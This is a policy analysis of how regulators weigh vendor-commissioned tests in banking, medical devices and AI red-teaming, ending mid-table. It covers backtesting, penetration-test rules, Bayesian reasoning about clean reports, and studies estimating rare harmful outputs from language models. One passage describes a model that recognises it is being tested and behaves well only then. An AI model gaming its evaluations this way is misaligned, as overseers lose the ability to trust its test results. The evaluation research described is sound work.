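Banks buy many models from vendors, who may refuse to share the code, data or method. SR 11-7 applied the same validation requirements to these models as to those built in-house. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge in their new guidance that a bank may not get this information, but maintain that the principles still apply. The bank, or an outside party, should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance. It should then keep comparing the model's output with actual results, and justify and evaluate any customisation.

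A bank that buys a fraud detector may never learn how it works, but within a few months the bank can count the frauds the detector missed and the honest payments it blocked. This gives the bank evidence that the vendor did not select. A regulator who has only the vendor's test report has no such evidence until the product is in use, and may not have it even then unless someone is required to report failures.

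The agencies are also rewriting their broader advice on suppliers. On 11 September 2026 they asked for comments on proposed third-party risk management guidance, and in November the OCC announced a longer comment period.

### Generative AI and the examiners' framework

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies excluded both because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications. It does not cover a chat assistant for customers, so the bank has to choose controls for the assistant under its general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns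 about AI themselves. The gap is awkward for adversarial testing because the excluded systems are the ones that customers can most easily attack in plain language.

In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 2 December.

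The OCC, one of the three agencies, issued a separate framework for its examiners on 4 November and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's current name for AI in general.) The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the framework is mainly suited to generative and agentic systems. The framework bases the level of control on what could go wrong rather than how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may justify "more independent validation", among other safeguards.

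According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework sets no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, and the independence of validation and testing can vary with the use. An examiner could use the framework to ask who ran adversarial tests on a bank's chat assistant and who those people report to, but it doesn't require the bank to have used outside testers or to have done such testing at all.

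State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), defines a model more broadly than the two American texts, which require a quantitative estimate. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) also allows qualitative output, so the definition is wide enough to include many language models. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23* (2023), SS1/23 also covers the risks of AI techniques such as machine learning. But the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) limits SS1/23 to firms that have permission to calculate capital with their own models.

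British validators are usually bank employees too. The PRA expects them to have the expertise to form an unbiased opinion and enough standing and incentive to report bad news. Internal auditors should verify this, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole arrangement. Whoever approves a model should also make sure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations, according to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023). When a bank buys a model, it must satisfy itself that someone has validated the model to the bank's internal standard, then validate its own use of the model.

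### Checking a bank's forecasts against its losses

Supervisors have one check that works no matter who validated the model. Some banks have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. These models produce a daily value-at-risk figure. At the 99% level, this is the loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A lower figure means the bank needs less capital, so the bank has a reason to understate the figure.

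The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, therefore requires a backtest. The bank compares each day's forecast with that day's result and counts an exception whenever the loss exceeds the forecast. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. Supervisors multiply the bank's value-at-risk by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions.

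| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in the US, EU and UK | Multiplier in the newer Basel standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The US, the EU and the UK have postponed the newer standard and were still using the older multipliers in early December 2026. Canada, Japan and Switzerland have moved to the newer multipliers, which are lower because they apply to a different and usually larger number, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases during a period of market stress. Under both standards, exceptions are counted against a 99% value-at-risk forecast. The newer standard also tests each trading desk separately, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year can no longer use its model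 to calculate capital.

Under the older rules, if a bank's value-at-risk averages $10 million, this part of its capital requirement is $30 million with four exceptions or fewer and $36.5 million with seven.

The zones allow for some exceptions by chance. If each day is independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions with a correct model is C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the terms gives a correct model an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year, but only about one chance in 4,000 of reaching the red. The test often misses moderate errors. If losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days, twice the rate the bank claims, the model has a 44% chance of finishing the year in the green zone, so the probability of detection is only 56%. At three times the claimed rate, it rises to 87%.

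The penalty is also mild. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its value-at-risk by about 12%, reporting $8.8 million instead of $10 million, gets twice the proper number of exceptions. With five exceptions, its capital requirement is 3.40 × $8.8 million, almost exactly the $30 million that an honest bank would hold in the green zone, so the higher multiplier does little more than cancel the gain from understating. Averaged over every possible number of exceptions, the understating bank would hold about 4% less capital than the honest one. Multipliers alone are a weak deterrent, and some banks have understated their risk despite them. Supervisors can also investigate the model and withdraw permission to use it, which is a much more serious threat.

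Supervisors can also be lenient. After markets fell sharply in early 2020, EU lawmakers let them disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from flaws in the model. This was sensible when a pandemic had upset everyone's forecasts, but it reintroduced judgement into a test that was attractive mainly because it required so little.

The backtest works because the bank makes a numerical forecast every day that can be compared with the next day's trading result. The bank reports both numbers, but trading profits and losses also go into accounts that auditors check. Adversarial testing rarely has results that can be checked this way. If a system had no known break-ins last year, it may be secure, capable attackers may not have tried, or they may have succeeded unnoticed. Regulators could still use part of the method by requiring vendors to predict, before release, how many attacks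 of a given kind will succeed once the system is in use. Regulators would then count the successful attacks that came to light and treat a large excess over the prediction as evidence that the original tests were weak.

### Controlled attacks on live financial systems

The financial rules closest to adversarial testing concern cybersecurity. In a threat-led penetration test, testers use threat intelligence to attack a firm's live systems the way real attackers probably would. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires these tests for firms that authorities select based on their importance and risk, such as the largest banks, payment firms and trading venues. Article 26 requires the selected firms to run a test at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval for a particular firm.

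The firm first identifies its critical or important functions, including those it has outsourced, and works out which of them the test should cover. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, which contains the detailed rules, requires the firm to set out this proposed scope in a document for the authority to approve. An outside intelligence provider then describes who might attack the firm and how, and the small group of employees who run the test choose at least three scenarios. The staff who defend the firm's systems don't know that a test is under way.

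The attack itself must last at least 12 weeks, during which the testers report weekly to the firm's control group and the authority's test managers. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or a way past the outer defences, to continue along the same route. This makes good use of limited time, because a real attacker might spend a year getting one employee's password, and testers who had to do the same would learn nothing about the systems behind it.

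These rules set a minimum level of attack effort, which the EU AI Act does not do for high-risk AI systems. External teams must ordinarily have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Three people working full time for 12 weeks would put in about 1,440 hours. An official reading the bank's report therefore knows the minimum effort behind it.

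Firms may use their own employees as testers under conditions set out in Article 27. The authority must approve the arrangement and verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running the test. The intelligence provider must be from outside the firm, and every third test must use external testers. Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, broadly the euro area's largest, must use external testers every time.

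With a test every three years, a firm that relies on its own staff could go nine years between external tests. Rotation is still a useful compromise. Internal testers know the systems and cost less, and they know that outside testers will eventually attack the same systems and may find what they missed. An AI regulator could adopt rotation at modest cost, but it would need a much shorter cycle for products that vendors replace every few months.

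External testers are not fully independent either, because the firm hires and pays them. The approved scope, the minimum duration and the weekly reports to the authority limit what the firm can gain by choosing a lenient team. A firm could still keep a weak system out of the test by arguing that the system does not support a critical function. A bank might say this about its customer chat assistant, for example, and the authority would need to know the bank's systems well enough to disagree.

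Afterwards, the testers have four weeks to write their report, which goes to the defenders and to the authority's test managers. The two sides then replay the attack together to see what the defenders missed. The authority receives a summary of the relevant findings, a plan for fixing the weaknesses and documents showing the firm followed the rules. It then issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements. Authorities in other EU countries can recognise this attestation, so the firm need not repeat the test for each of them. There is no pass mark, so a bank whose testers took control of its payment system can still receive the attestation if it ran the test properly and produced an acceptable plan for repairs.

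## What medical device rules say about who may test

Medical device manufacturers also run or commission most of their own tests. In the United States, they send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the evidence before most moderate-risk and high-risk devices go on sale and can refuse a product. The FDA does not normally run its own tests.

The route to market depends mainly on risk. A pacemaker normally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Most low-risk devices need no review.

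### Section 524B and the tests the FDA recommends

Since March 2023, connected devices have had to meet security requirements under section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*). The section applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, that can connect to the internet, and that has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the connection requirement broadly, so a USB port that only service engineers use is enough to meet it.

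The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and it must issue patches. US law prohibits manufacturers from failing to maintain these processes or issue patches.

Section 524B does not mention penetration testing or specify who should test. Congress let the FDA decide what information an application must contain and add requirements by regulation. For now, the agency describes the tests it wants in non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026. A manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way, but leaving out a recommended test is risky because the FDA also decides the application.

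The FDA recommends four kinds of security test:

- Requirements tests check that the manufacturer built every security feature it had planned.
- Threat mitigation tests check that the defences work against the attacks in the manufacturer's threat model.
- Vulnerability tests look for weaknesses by sending the device malformed data, scanning it for known flaws, searching its code for default passwords and checking whether several small flaws add up to a serious one.
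- Penetration tests go further, because the testers try to exploit the weaknesses they find.

Requirements and mitigation tests are only as good as the manufacturer's list of features and threats. The other two kinds of test can find problems nobody at the firm had thought of, if the testers have enough time and skill.

The FDA also explains why ordinary software testing is a poor substitute for security testing. Suppose an infusion pump freezes if two particular messages reach it in the same millisecond, which happens by accident about once in ten years. An engineer might reasonably leave that fault alone, but an attacker who discovers it can freeze the pump at will by sending both messages. A low failure rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence about what happens under attack, and the FDA wants manufacturers to reassess such faults for their security effects.

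FDA reviewers can act on what a manufacturer submits. The agency gives the example of software that relays patient alarms to a nursing station but lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. In that case, the FDA may ask the manufacturer for more performance data. If the data are inadequate, it would probably find the product not substantially equivalent to its predicate, which keeps it off the market by that route.

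The amount of evidence should grow with the security risk, so an unconnected thermometer needs much less than a thermometer that controls a treatment. Manufacturers also need less evidence for changes to an existing device that are unlikely to affect security. The FDA's examples include a new algorithm that doesn't change the software's structure or connections. That makes sense for a pump's dosing formula but less sense for AI, because a retrained model that reads scans may have the same structure and connections as the old one and still misread manipulated images that the old one handled correctly. The FDA intends to consider known security concerns for any type of change, but this helps only if someone has already found the weakness.

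### What a penetration test report should contain

The FDA asks for the penetration test report itself, which should include five elements. Together, these elements disclose much of the attack budget, but the guidance sets no minimum for any of them.

| Element of the report | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|
| Testers' independence and technical expertise | How much experience they need, and when they must come from outside |
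| Scope | Which parts of the device and connected systems the testers may skip |
| Duration | How many people worked on the test, and for how many hours |
| Methods | How much inside information the testers should have |
| Results, findings and observations | Whether to count the attacks that failed |

Duration is the most misleading of the five elements. Suppose one pump manufacturer hires a single tester for half a day a week over eight weeks, about 32 hours in total, and another hires four people full time for two weeks, about 320 hours. Both firms could give the FDA all five elements, but a reviewer comparing only the durations would wrongly rank the first test higher because it lasted four times as long. The EU's rules for attacks on live financial systems avoid this problem by setting a minimum team as well as a minimum number of weeks.

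How much testers can see of a device's design matters as much as how long they have. The University of Minnesota's *The Center for Medical Device Cybersecurity and its Members Uncover Industry Needs* distinguishes white-box tests, in which testers can see the code and design documents, from black-box tests, in which they get only the finished device, and gray-box tests, which fall in between. A black-box test approximates what a stranger could do with a stolen pump in the same time. Giving testers the code can make up for the extra months a real attacker might have, much as a "leg-up" does in tests on banks.

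A narrow scope can also hide serious flaws. The FDA counts update servers and connections to hospital networks among the "related systems" that a manufacturer must consider. If the testers attacked only the pump, they could truthfully report no serious flaw even though anyone who broke into the update server could install malicious software on every pump in use. The report should state its scope, so an attentive reviewer can spot the omission.

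The FDA says the manufacturer should indicate whether the testers were its own staff or outsiders, and how separate they were from the people who designed the device. An in-house team could meet the standard, but the agency says the firm may in some cases need third parties to get enough separation. It doesn't specify those cases, though an obvious one would be a start-up whose only security engineer also designed a pump's wireless link. The agency's stated concern is that someone should deal properly with the problems that testing reveals, which is close to what US bank supervisors mean by influence.

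When outsiders test a device, the FDA wants their original report. The guidance doesn't say why, but probably it is because a manufacturer writing its own summary could soften the findings, for example by changing "we took control of the pump" to "testers identified an opportunity to strengthen authentication". The reviewer can compare the original report with the manufacturer's separate assessment of each finding. That assessment should explain why the firm has postponed or decided against any repair. For postponed repairs, the firm should also give a timetable and state whether devices sold in the meantime will get the update.

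The guidance does not stop a manufacturer from negotiating with testers over a draft report before they sign the final version. It asks for "any associated reports", so a firm that commissioned two tests should submit both. But the FDA has no list of commissioned tests and may never learn that a report is missing.

Manufacturers should also describe how they discovered each known vulnerability, so that the agency can judge whether their methods were strong enough. If customers and outside researchers found most of the flaws in a firm's last product, a clean report from the same in-house team on the firm's next product deserves less trust.

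### Practices written by the industry and its testers

In 2026 the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership between US health agencies and the device industry, published a common approach to penetration testing, *Validating Medical Device Cybersecurity Through Penetration Testing*. It covers how to set the scope from realistic threats, choose testers with suitable expertise and independence, run the test, decide how to handle the findings and report them to regulators. MDIC says manufacturers previously had to pick from a "patchwork of vendor-specific methods" that gave them little basis for comparing tests.

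Common methods would also help the FDA, since a reviewer who reads dozens of reports needs to know whether "two weeks of gray-box testing" means the same thing in each. FDA staff took part in the work, but the practices are not FDA guidance and the agency has not endorsed them. A manufacturer that follows them can't assume its test will satisfy a reviewer.

The people who worked on these practices also had interests in them. MDIC's working group included people from the manufacturers Johnson & Johnson, BD and Boston Scientific, an FDA official, and Michelle Jump of the security firm MedSec. In testimony to Congress, Jump (2025) described a firm that sells manufacturers both regulatory consulting and penetration tests, and whose clients account for more than 70% of the global device industry by revenue. A tester with that many clients depends less on any one of them, which should make it harder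 to pressure. But if the same firm advises on a device's security design and then tests it, the firm is partly judging its own advice. The FDA's question about whether testers are independent of the designers should reveal this conflict, provided the manufacturer counts consultants as designers.

### How the FDA checks laboratories, reviewers and investigators

Device regulators have dealt with commissioned evidence for much longer than with hacking, and several of their older safeguards address problems that the cybersecurity guidance does not resolve.

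Under the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which check whether laboratories are competent to run particular standard tests. The FDA then accredits the laboratories that qualify. A manufacturer that uses one can send a test summary instead of full details, and the FDA will generally accept the laboratory's finding that the device meets the standard. The FDA can still question a result or withdraw a laboratory's accreditation.

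ASCA began with tests of electrical safety and of how materials affect the body. Standards can specify these tests in detail, including the voltage or how many hours a sample spends in a solution, so two competent laboratories should get similar results. Competent red teams often get different results because so much depends on which attacks they think of. Accrediting penetration testers would exclude incompetent ones, but it would not justify accepting a summary in place of the full report. Accreditation also assesses a laboratory's skill, not who owns it, and a manufacturer's in-house laboratory may apply.

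The FDA also lets outsiders do some of its reviewing. For eligible 510(k) devices, a manufacturer may send its application to an accredited review organisation, which examines it and sends a recommendation to the FDA. The agency makes the final decision, normally within 30 days. The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, as with a notified body in Europe, but the law requires the reviewer to be independent of device manufacturers.

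When Congress created this programme in 1997, it barred outside reviewers from assessing moderate-risk devices that needed clinical data, and told the health department to report within three years on whether to lift that restriction, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Congress has since rewritten the limits, though high-risk devices remain excluded. The programme relieves the FDA of some work and can get a product to market sooner, but it produces no new test results, because an outside reviewer reads the same file that the FDA would have read.

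Clinical trials have stricter rules on money. Under Part 54 of the FDA's regulations, a company that relies on a trial must disclose certain financial ties between the trial's investigators and the company, or certify that there are none. It must disclose any payment that depends on the result, any stake an investigator has in the product (a patent, for example), shares in a listed sponsor worth more than $50,000, and other payments of more than $25,000 beyond the cost of the study. Both dollar limits apply during the study and for a year afterward.

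These ties do not disqualify the investigator, but the FDA can audit the data, ask for a further analysis or another study, or refuse to rely on the trial. The approach would transfer easily to AI. A red team that earned $2 million from a developer last year, and hopes to do so again, would report the figure, and the regulator could then decide whether to repeat part of the test. At present, manufacturers can decide for themselves what makes a penetration tester "independent", since the guidance does not call for disclosing payment amounts.

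Disclosure relies on the applicant's honesty, so the FDA also inspects. Its staff can visit factories, clinical trial sites and laboratories that do safety studies, and compare what the applicant submitted with the original records. Some laboratories have sent the agency fabricated data. New quality rules that took effect on 2 February 2026 ended an exemption that had kept inspectors from routinely seeing manufacturers' internal audit reports. For a penetration test, an inspector could ask for the testers' logs and see whether the "eight weeks" contained 32 hours of work or 1,280.

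Registration deals with a different problem, selective reporting. US law requires sponsors of most controlled device trials, apart from small feasibility studies, to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry must name the trial's primary outcomes. Results are generally due within a year after data collection for the primary outcome ends, though sponsors can delay publication for devices not yet on the market. A company that runs three trials and gets a favorable result in only one will have left a record of the other two, and it can't easily change the primary outcome after seeing the data.

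No such register exists for penetration tests. The FDA approves the plans of risky clinical trials in advance, but even then its guidance doesn't specifically recommend submitting security test results. The agency usually learns about a penetration test after it has ended, from the party that commissioned it.

A register would cost little to run. Before each test intended to support an application, the manufacturer would record the date, the device version, the testers, the scope and the planned effort. These records could stay private, since publishing them might help attackers, as long as the FDA could see them. The hard part would be deciding where debugging ends and testing begins, as it is with the test logs that the EU AI Act requires. A firm could still attack its product informally until it was confident of passing and register only the final attempt, but it could no longer hire three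 outside teams and submit only the report from the one that found nothing.

### Who assesses devices in the EU

The EU has no equivalent of the FDA for medical devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), notified bodies assess the manufacturer and its evidence before sale, and national authorities supervise the notified bodies. How much a notified body reads depends on the class of device. Under the usual procedure, in Annex IX, the classes work like this:

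| Class | Example | Notified body before sale? | Technical files reviewed before the first certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Manual wheelchair | Usually not | Usually none |
| IIa | Hearing aid | Yes | At least one device from each category |
| IIb | Infusion pump | Yes | At least one from each narrower group, and every device for most implants |
| III | Pacemaker | Yes | Every device |

Class I devices need a notified body only for particular aspects, such as sterility if the manufacturer sells them sterile. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so most medical AI needs a notified body. In classes IIa and IIb, the notified body reviews test reports for only a sample of devices. If a firm sells six similar infusion pumps, the notified body may have read the reports for only one of them when it issues the first certificate. It reads others later, following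 a sampling plan.

During a file review, the notified body can demand further evidence. It must also run adequate physical or laboratory tests or ask the manufacturer to run them. Because the notified body can leave this testing to the manufacturer, device law is weaker on this point than the AI Act, which requires a notified body to test directly if it finds the vendor's tests unsatisfactory.

After certification, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year. It must also carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The EU tightened this practice after a French firm filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The manufacturer can't prepare a special batch for an unannounced audit, in which the body normally tests a sample of finished or partly finished devices against the approved file. The body can take samples from the market instead or as well.

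Sample tests work well for silicone, because a dishonest manufacturer can list one material in the file and use another in the product. Every copy of a software version is identical, so testing ten copies reveals no more than testing one, but versions and attacks change over time. The useful counterpart for software would be for the notified body to arrive unannounced, take the version that hospitals are running, and repeat the manufacturer's attacks along with some of its own. For AI that runs on the vendor's servers, the body would need to test through an ordinary customer's account, since otherwise the vendor could give it a better-protected version.

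As under the AI Act, the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body but may not apply to two at once. It must also disclose earlier refusals and any applications it withdrew before a decision. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Rotation makes an auditor less likely to grow too friendly with the firm, but the next auditor works for the same notified body, which still has an interest in keeping the client.

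In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform. It would relax the classification rules for certain devices, end the fixed five-year recertification cycle and make notified bodies' timetables more predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. By early December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee had approved a version that largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final law.

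Manufacturers have long complained about the cost and delay of recertification, and re-reviewing an unchanged file for a hypodermic needle probably protects few patients. Their case against it is weaker for connected devices. A pump that resisted every known attack in 2026 may be easy to break into by 2031 even if the pump hasn't changed, and a fixed renewal date obliges someone outside the firm to ask when the firm last ran a test. Looser classification would matter more where it moves a device from class IIa to class I, because notified bodies don't review most class I devices.

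The Commission's proposal would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Notified bodies' duty to test AI themselves, which the Digital Omnibus left in place, would then no longer cover medical AI unless lawmakers added it to device law. Otherwise, notified bodies could still either run a test or ask the manufacturer to run it.

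## What a clean report is worth in theory

Under most rules for AI, banking and medical devices, an official reads a test report that the vendor wrote or paid for. How much a clean report should reassure the official depends on how likely a serious flaw was before testing, the chance that the test would have found such a flaw (the detection probability), and whether the vendor would have disclosed the finding. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these three factors.

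### Updating on a clean report

Imagine 1,000 systems awaiting release, of which 300 have a serious flaw. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.) Testers with a detection probability of 90% catch 270 of the flawed systems and miss 30. The 700 sound systems also get clean reports, so there are 730 clean reports in all, and 30 of them, about 4%, belong to flawed systems. If *p* is the probability of a serious flaw before the test and *d* is the detection probability, the general formula is:

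P(flaw, given a clean report) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top of the fraction is the share of systems that are flawed and slip through, and the bottom is the share that get clean reports. The formula assumes that testers never report a serious flaw in a sound system. With *p* = 0.3, it gives these results:

| What lies behind the clean report | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| A weak test (d = 0.2) | 26% |
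| A strong test (d = 0.9) | 4% |
| Both tests, if their misses are independent | 3% |
| The strong test, if the vendor hides half of what it finds | 19% |
| One moderate test (d = 0.6) | 15% |
| Five moderate tests, if the vendor shows only a clean one | 28% |

The weak test barely changes the official's starting estimate of 30%. Hiding half the findings cuts the probability of detection from 0.9 to 0.45.

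The last row shows the effect of selective reporting. If a flaw exists and the vendor runs five independent campaigns, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. So a vendor that shows only a campaign that missed it can nearly always produce a clean report. An official who thinks there was only one campaign will put the risk at 15%, about half the correct figure. If all five had come back clean and the vendor had shown them all, the risk would be about 0.4%.

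The starting probability matters as much as the test. If only 5% of similar products have serious flaws, a clean report from the weak test leaves a 4% chance of a serious flaw, the same as the strong test leaves when 30% of products are flawed. Less testing can be reasonable for a vendor with a good record, provided that the record comes from something other than its own clean reports.

The 3% for both tests assumes that they miss flaws independently, which is often false. Testers who trained together and use the same library of attacks will tend to miss the same things. The second test's value depends on how likely it is to find a flaw that the first missed. Suppose the first test has a detection probability of 0.9, and a second team using the same methods finds only 10% of what the first missed. Its clean report lowers the risk from 4.1% to 3.7%. A clean report from a team that finds only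 half of all flaws, but uses unrelated methods, lowers it to 2.1%. An official choosing a second tester should therefore care more about different methods than about overall skill.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an extreme version of this problem. If a model recognises that it is being tested and follows a single policy of behaving well, every test measures that same policy. More tests, or more kinds of test, can't reveal more about the model than that policy does.

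### What 300 failed attacks rule out

Nobody knows the detection probability of a real red-team exercise, but testers can count their failed attempts and use that number to put an upper bound on the success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This 95% upper bound is called the "rule of three". After 300 failed attempts the bound is 1%, meaning a true rate above 1% would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty.

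A 1% bound on the success rate per attempt gives little assurance against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 300 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The test therefore does not rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance, the testers would need about 17,500 failed attempts, some 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

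Even that calculation depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the attempts are independent, but 300 rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to 300. The second is that future attackers will resemble the testers. In the earlier example of the bank's chat assistant, Team A's 500 failed requests give a bound of 0.6%, but that bound covers only Team A's way of attacking, and Team C's specialists succeeded on 80% of the same requests.

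Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security firm APIsec, asks how much a clean result helps distinguish a given rate of harmful answers from half that rate. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would cut an official's suspicion of the higher rate from 30% to about 3%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would cut that suspicion only to 25%. So an ordinary benchmark can provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

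A high attack success rate doesn't make a test informative either. Kaur compares an attack that works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones with another that works on 90% and 85%. When the first attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. When the second fails, they fall by only a third, and even five independent failures of the second attack are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the first. An official therefore needs to know how often a vendor's attacks succeed on unsafe systems and how often they succeed on safe ones, not just how often they have succeeded elsewhere.

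### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A model that answers a million requests a day and fails on one in a million will produce one failure a day on average. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million clean attempts to show that the failure rate was no higher than that. Plain repeated sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

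Language models pose an extra difficulty because they choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may work the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without any jailbreak. When it always chose the likeliest next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, and which of the two models ranked as safer depended on the number of samples. Some of the increase may be error by the automated judge, since a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But a vendor that tries each request once does not test what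 happens when users keep retrying.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They first measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance, however small, that it draws out the unwanted behaviour. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values to predict how the worst case grows with the number of requests. The line relates −log(−log *P*), where *P* is the elicitation probability, to the logarithm of the number of requests, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log *P* by a constant factor.

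Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of working and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are −9.2 and −6.9, so the factor for each tenfold increase in requests is 0.75. Applying it twice more gives −3.9, so the worst of 100,000 requests should work about 2% of the time. The testers might not have seen any successes in their small sample.

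The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst request's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This is impressive for forecasts of something nobody has seen, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

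Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would take too much compute. They also assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals break that assumption. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions.

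Angell and colleagues estimate risk more directly. They make the model less safe by altering its internal activity, sample answers from the altered version, then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording can shift its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

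Both methods can make a small test much more informative, and both give an advantage to testers with access to the model's internals or at least its word probabilities. The vendor always has that access, but outsiders have it only if someone grants it. A regulator could ask vendors for forecasts of this kind instead of a statement that no attack succeeded, and have an outside team with the same access check a sample.

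### When silence counts as bad news

So far we have treated the vendor's budget and honesty as fixed. In reality, the vendor chooses both, knowing that officials will react to what it shows them.

Officials need not force vendors to disclose anything, according to one optimistic argument. Suppose every vendor has a score from 0 to 100 that it can prove but may withhold. If officials treat a missing score as 50, the average, every vendor above 50 will disclose its score. The remaining vendors then average 25, so those above 25 will also want to disclose their scores, and the process continues until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling and usually credit it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The argument works only if officials know the vendor has a score to withhold.

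Hidden testing doesn't always stop the unravelling. In Emeric Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), a firm decides in secret how much research to do, then chooses which results to report. It ends up reporting everything, because officials can work out how much research was in the firm's interest and assume that any missing results were bad. The firm also does more research than it would if officials could watch, which makes it worse off but can benefit society. Henry concludes that compulsory disclosure can reduce welfare, though he also identifies cases where firms do withhold evidence.

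The result depends on the firm fixing the amount of research in advance. Red teams rarely work like that, since a vendor can look at the results so far before deciding whether to pay for another week. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a firm that decides after each test whether to run another and can hide any result. Officials can then predict the firm's plan but not how many tests it ran, so unravelling fails.

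In a numerical example of their model, half of all products are good, and each test gives the right answer seven times out of eight. A firm wants approval whether or not its product is good, and officials approve if they see one favourable result.

| Value of approval ÷ cost of one test | What the firm does after a failed test | Chance that a product with one favourable result is good |
|---|---|---|
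| 4 | Gives up | 88% |
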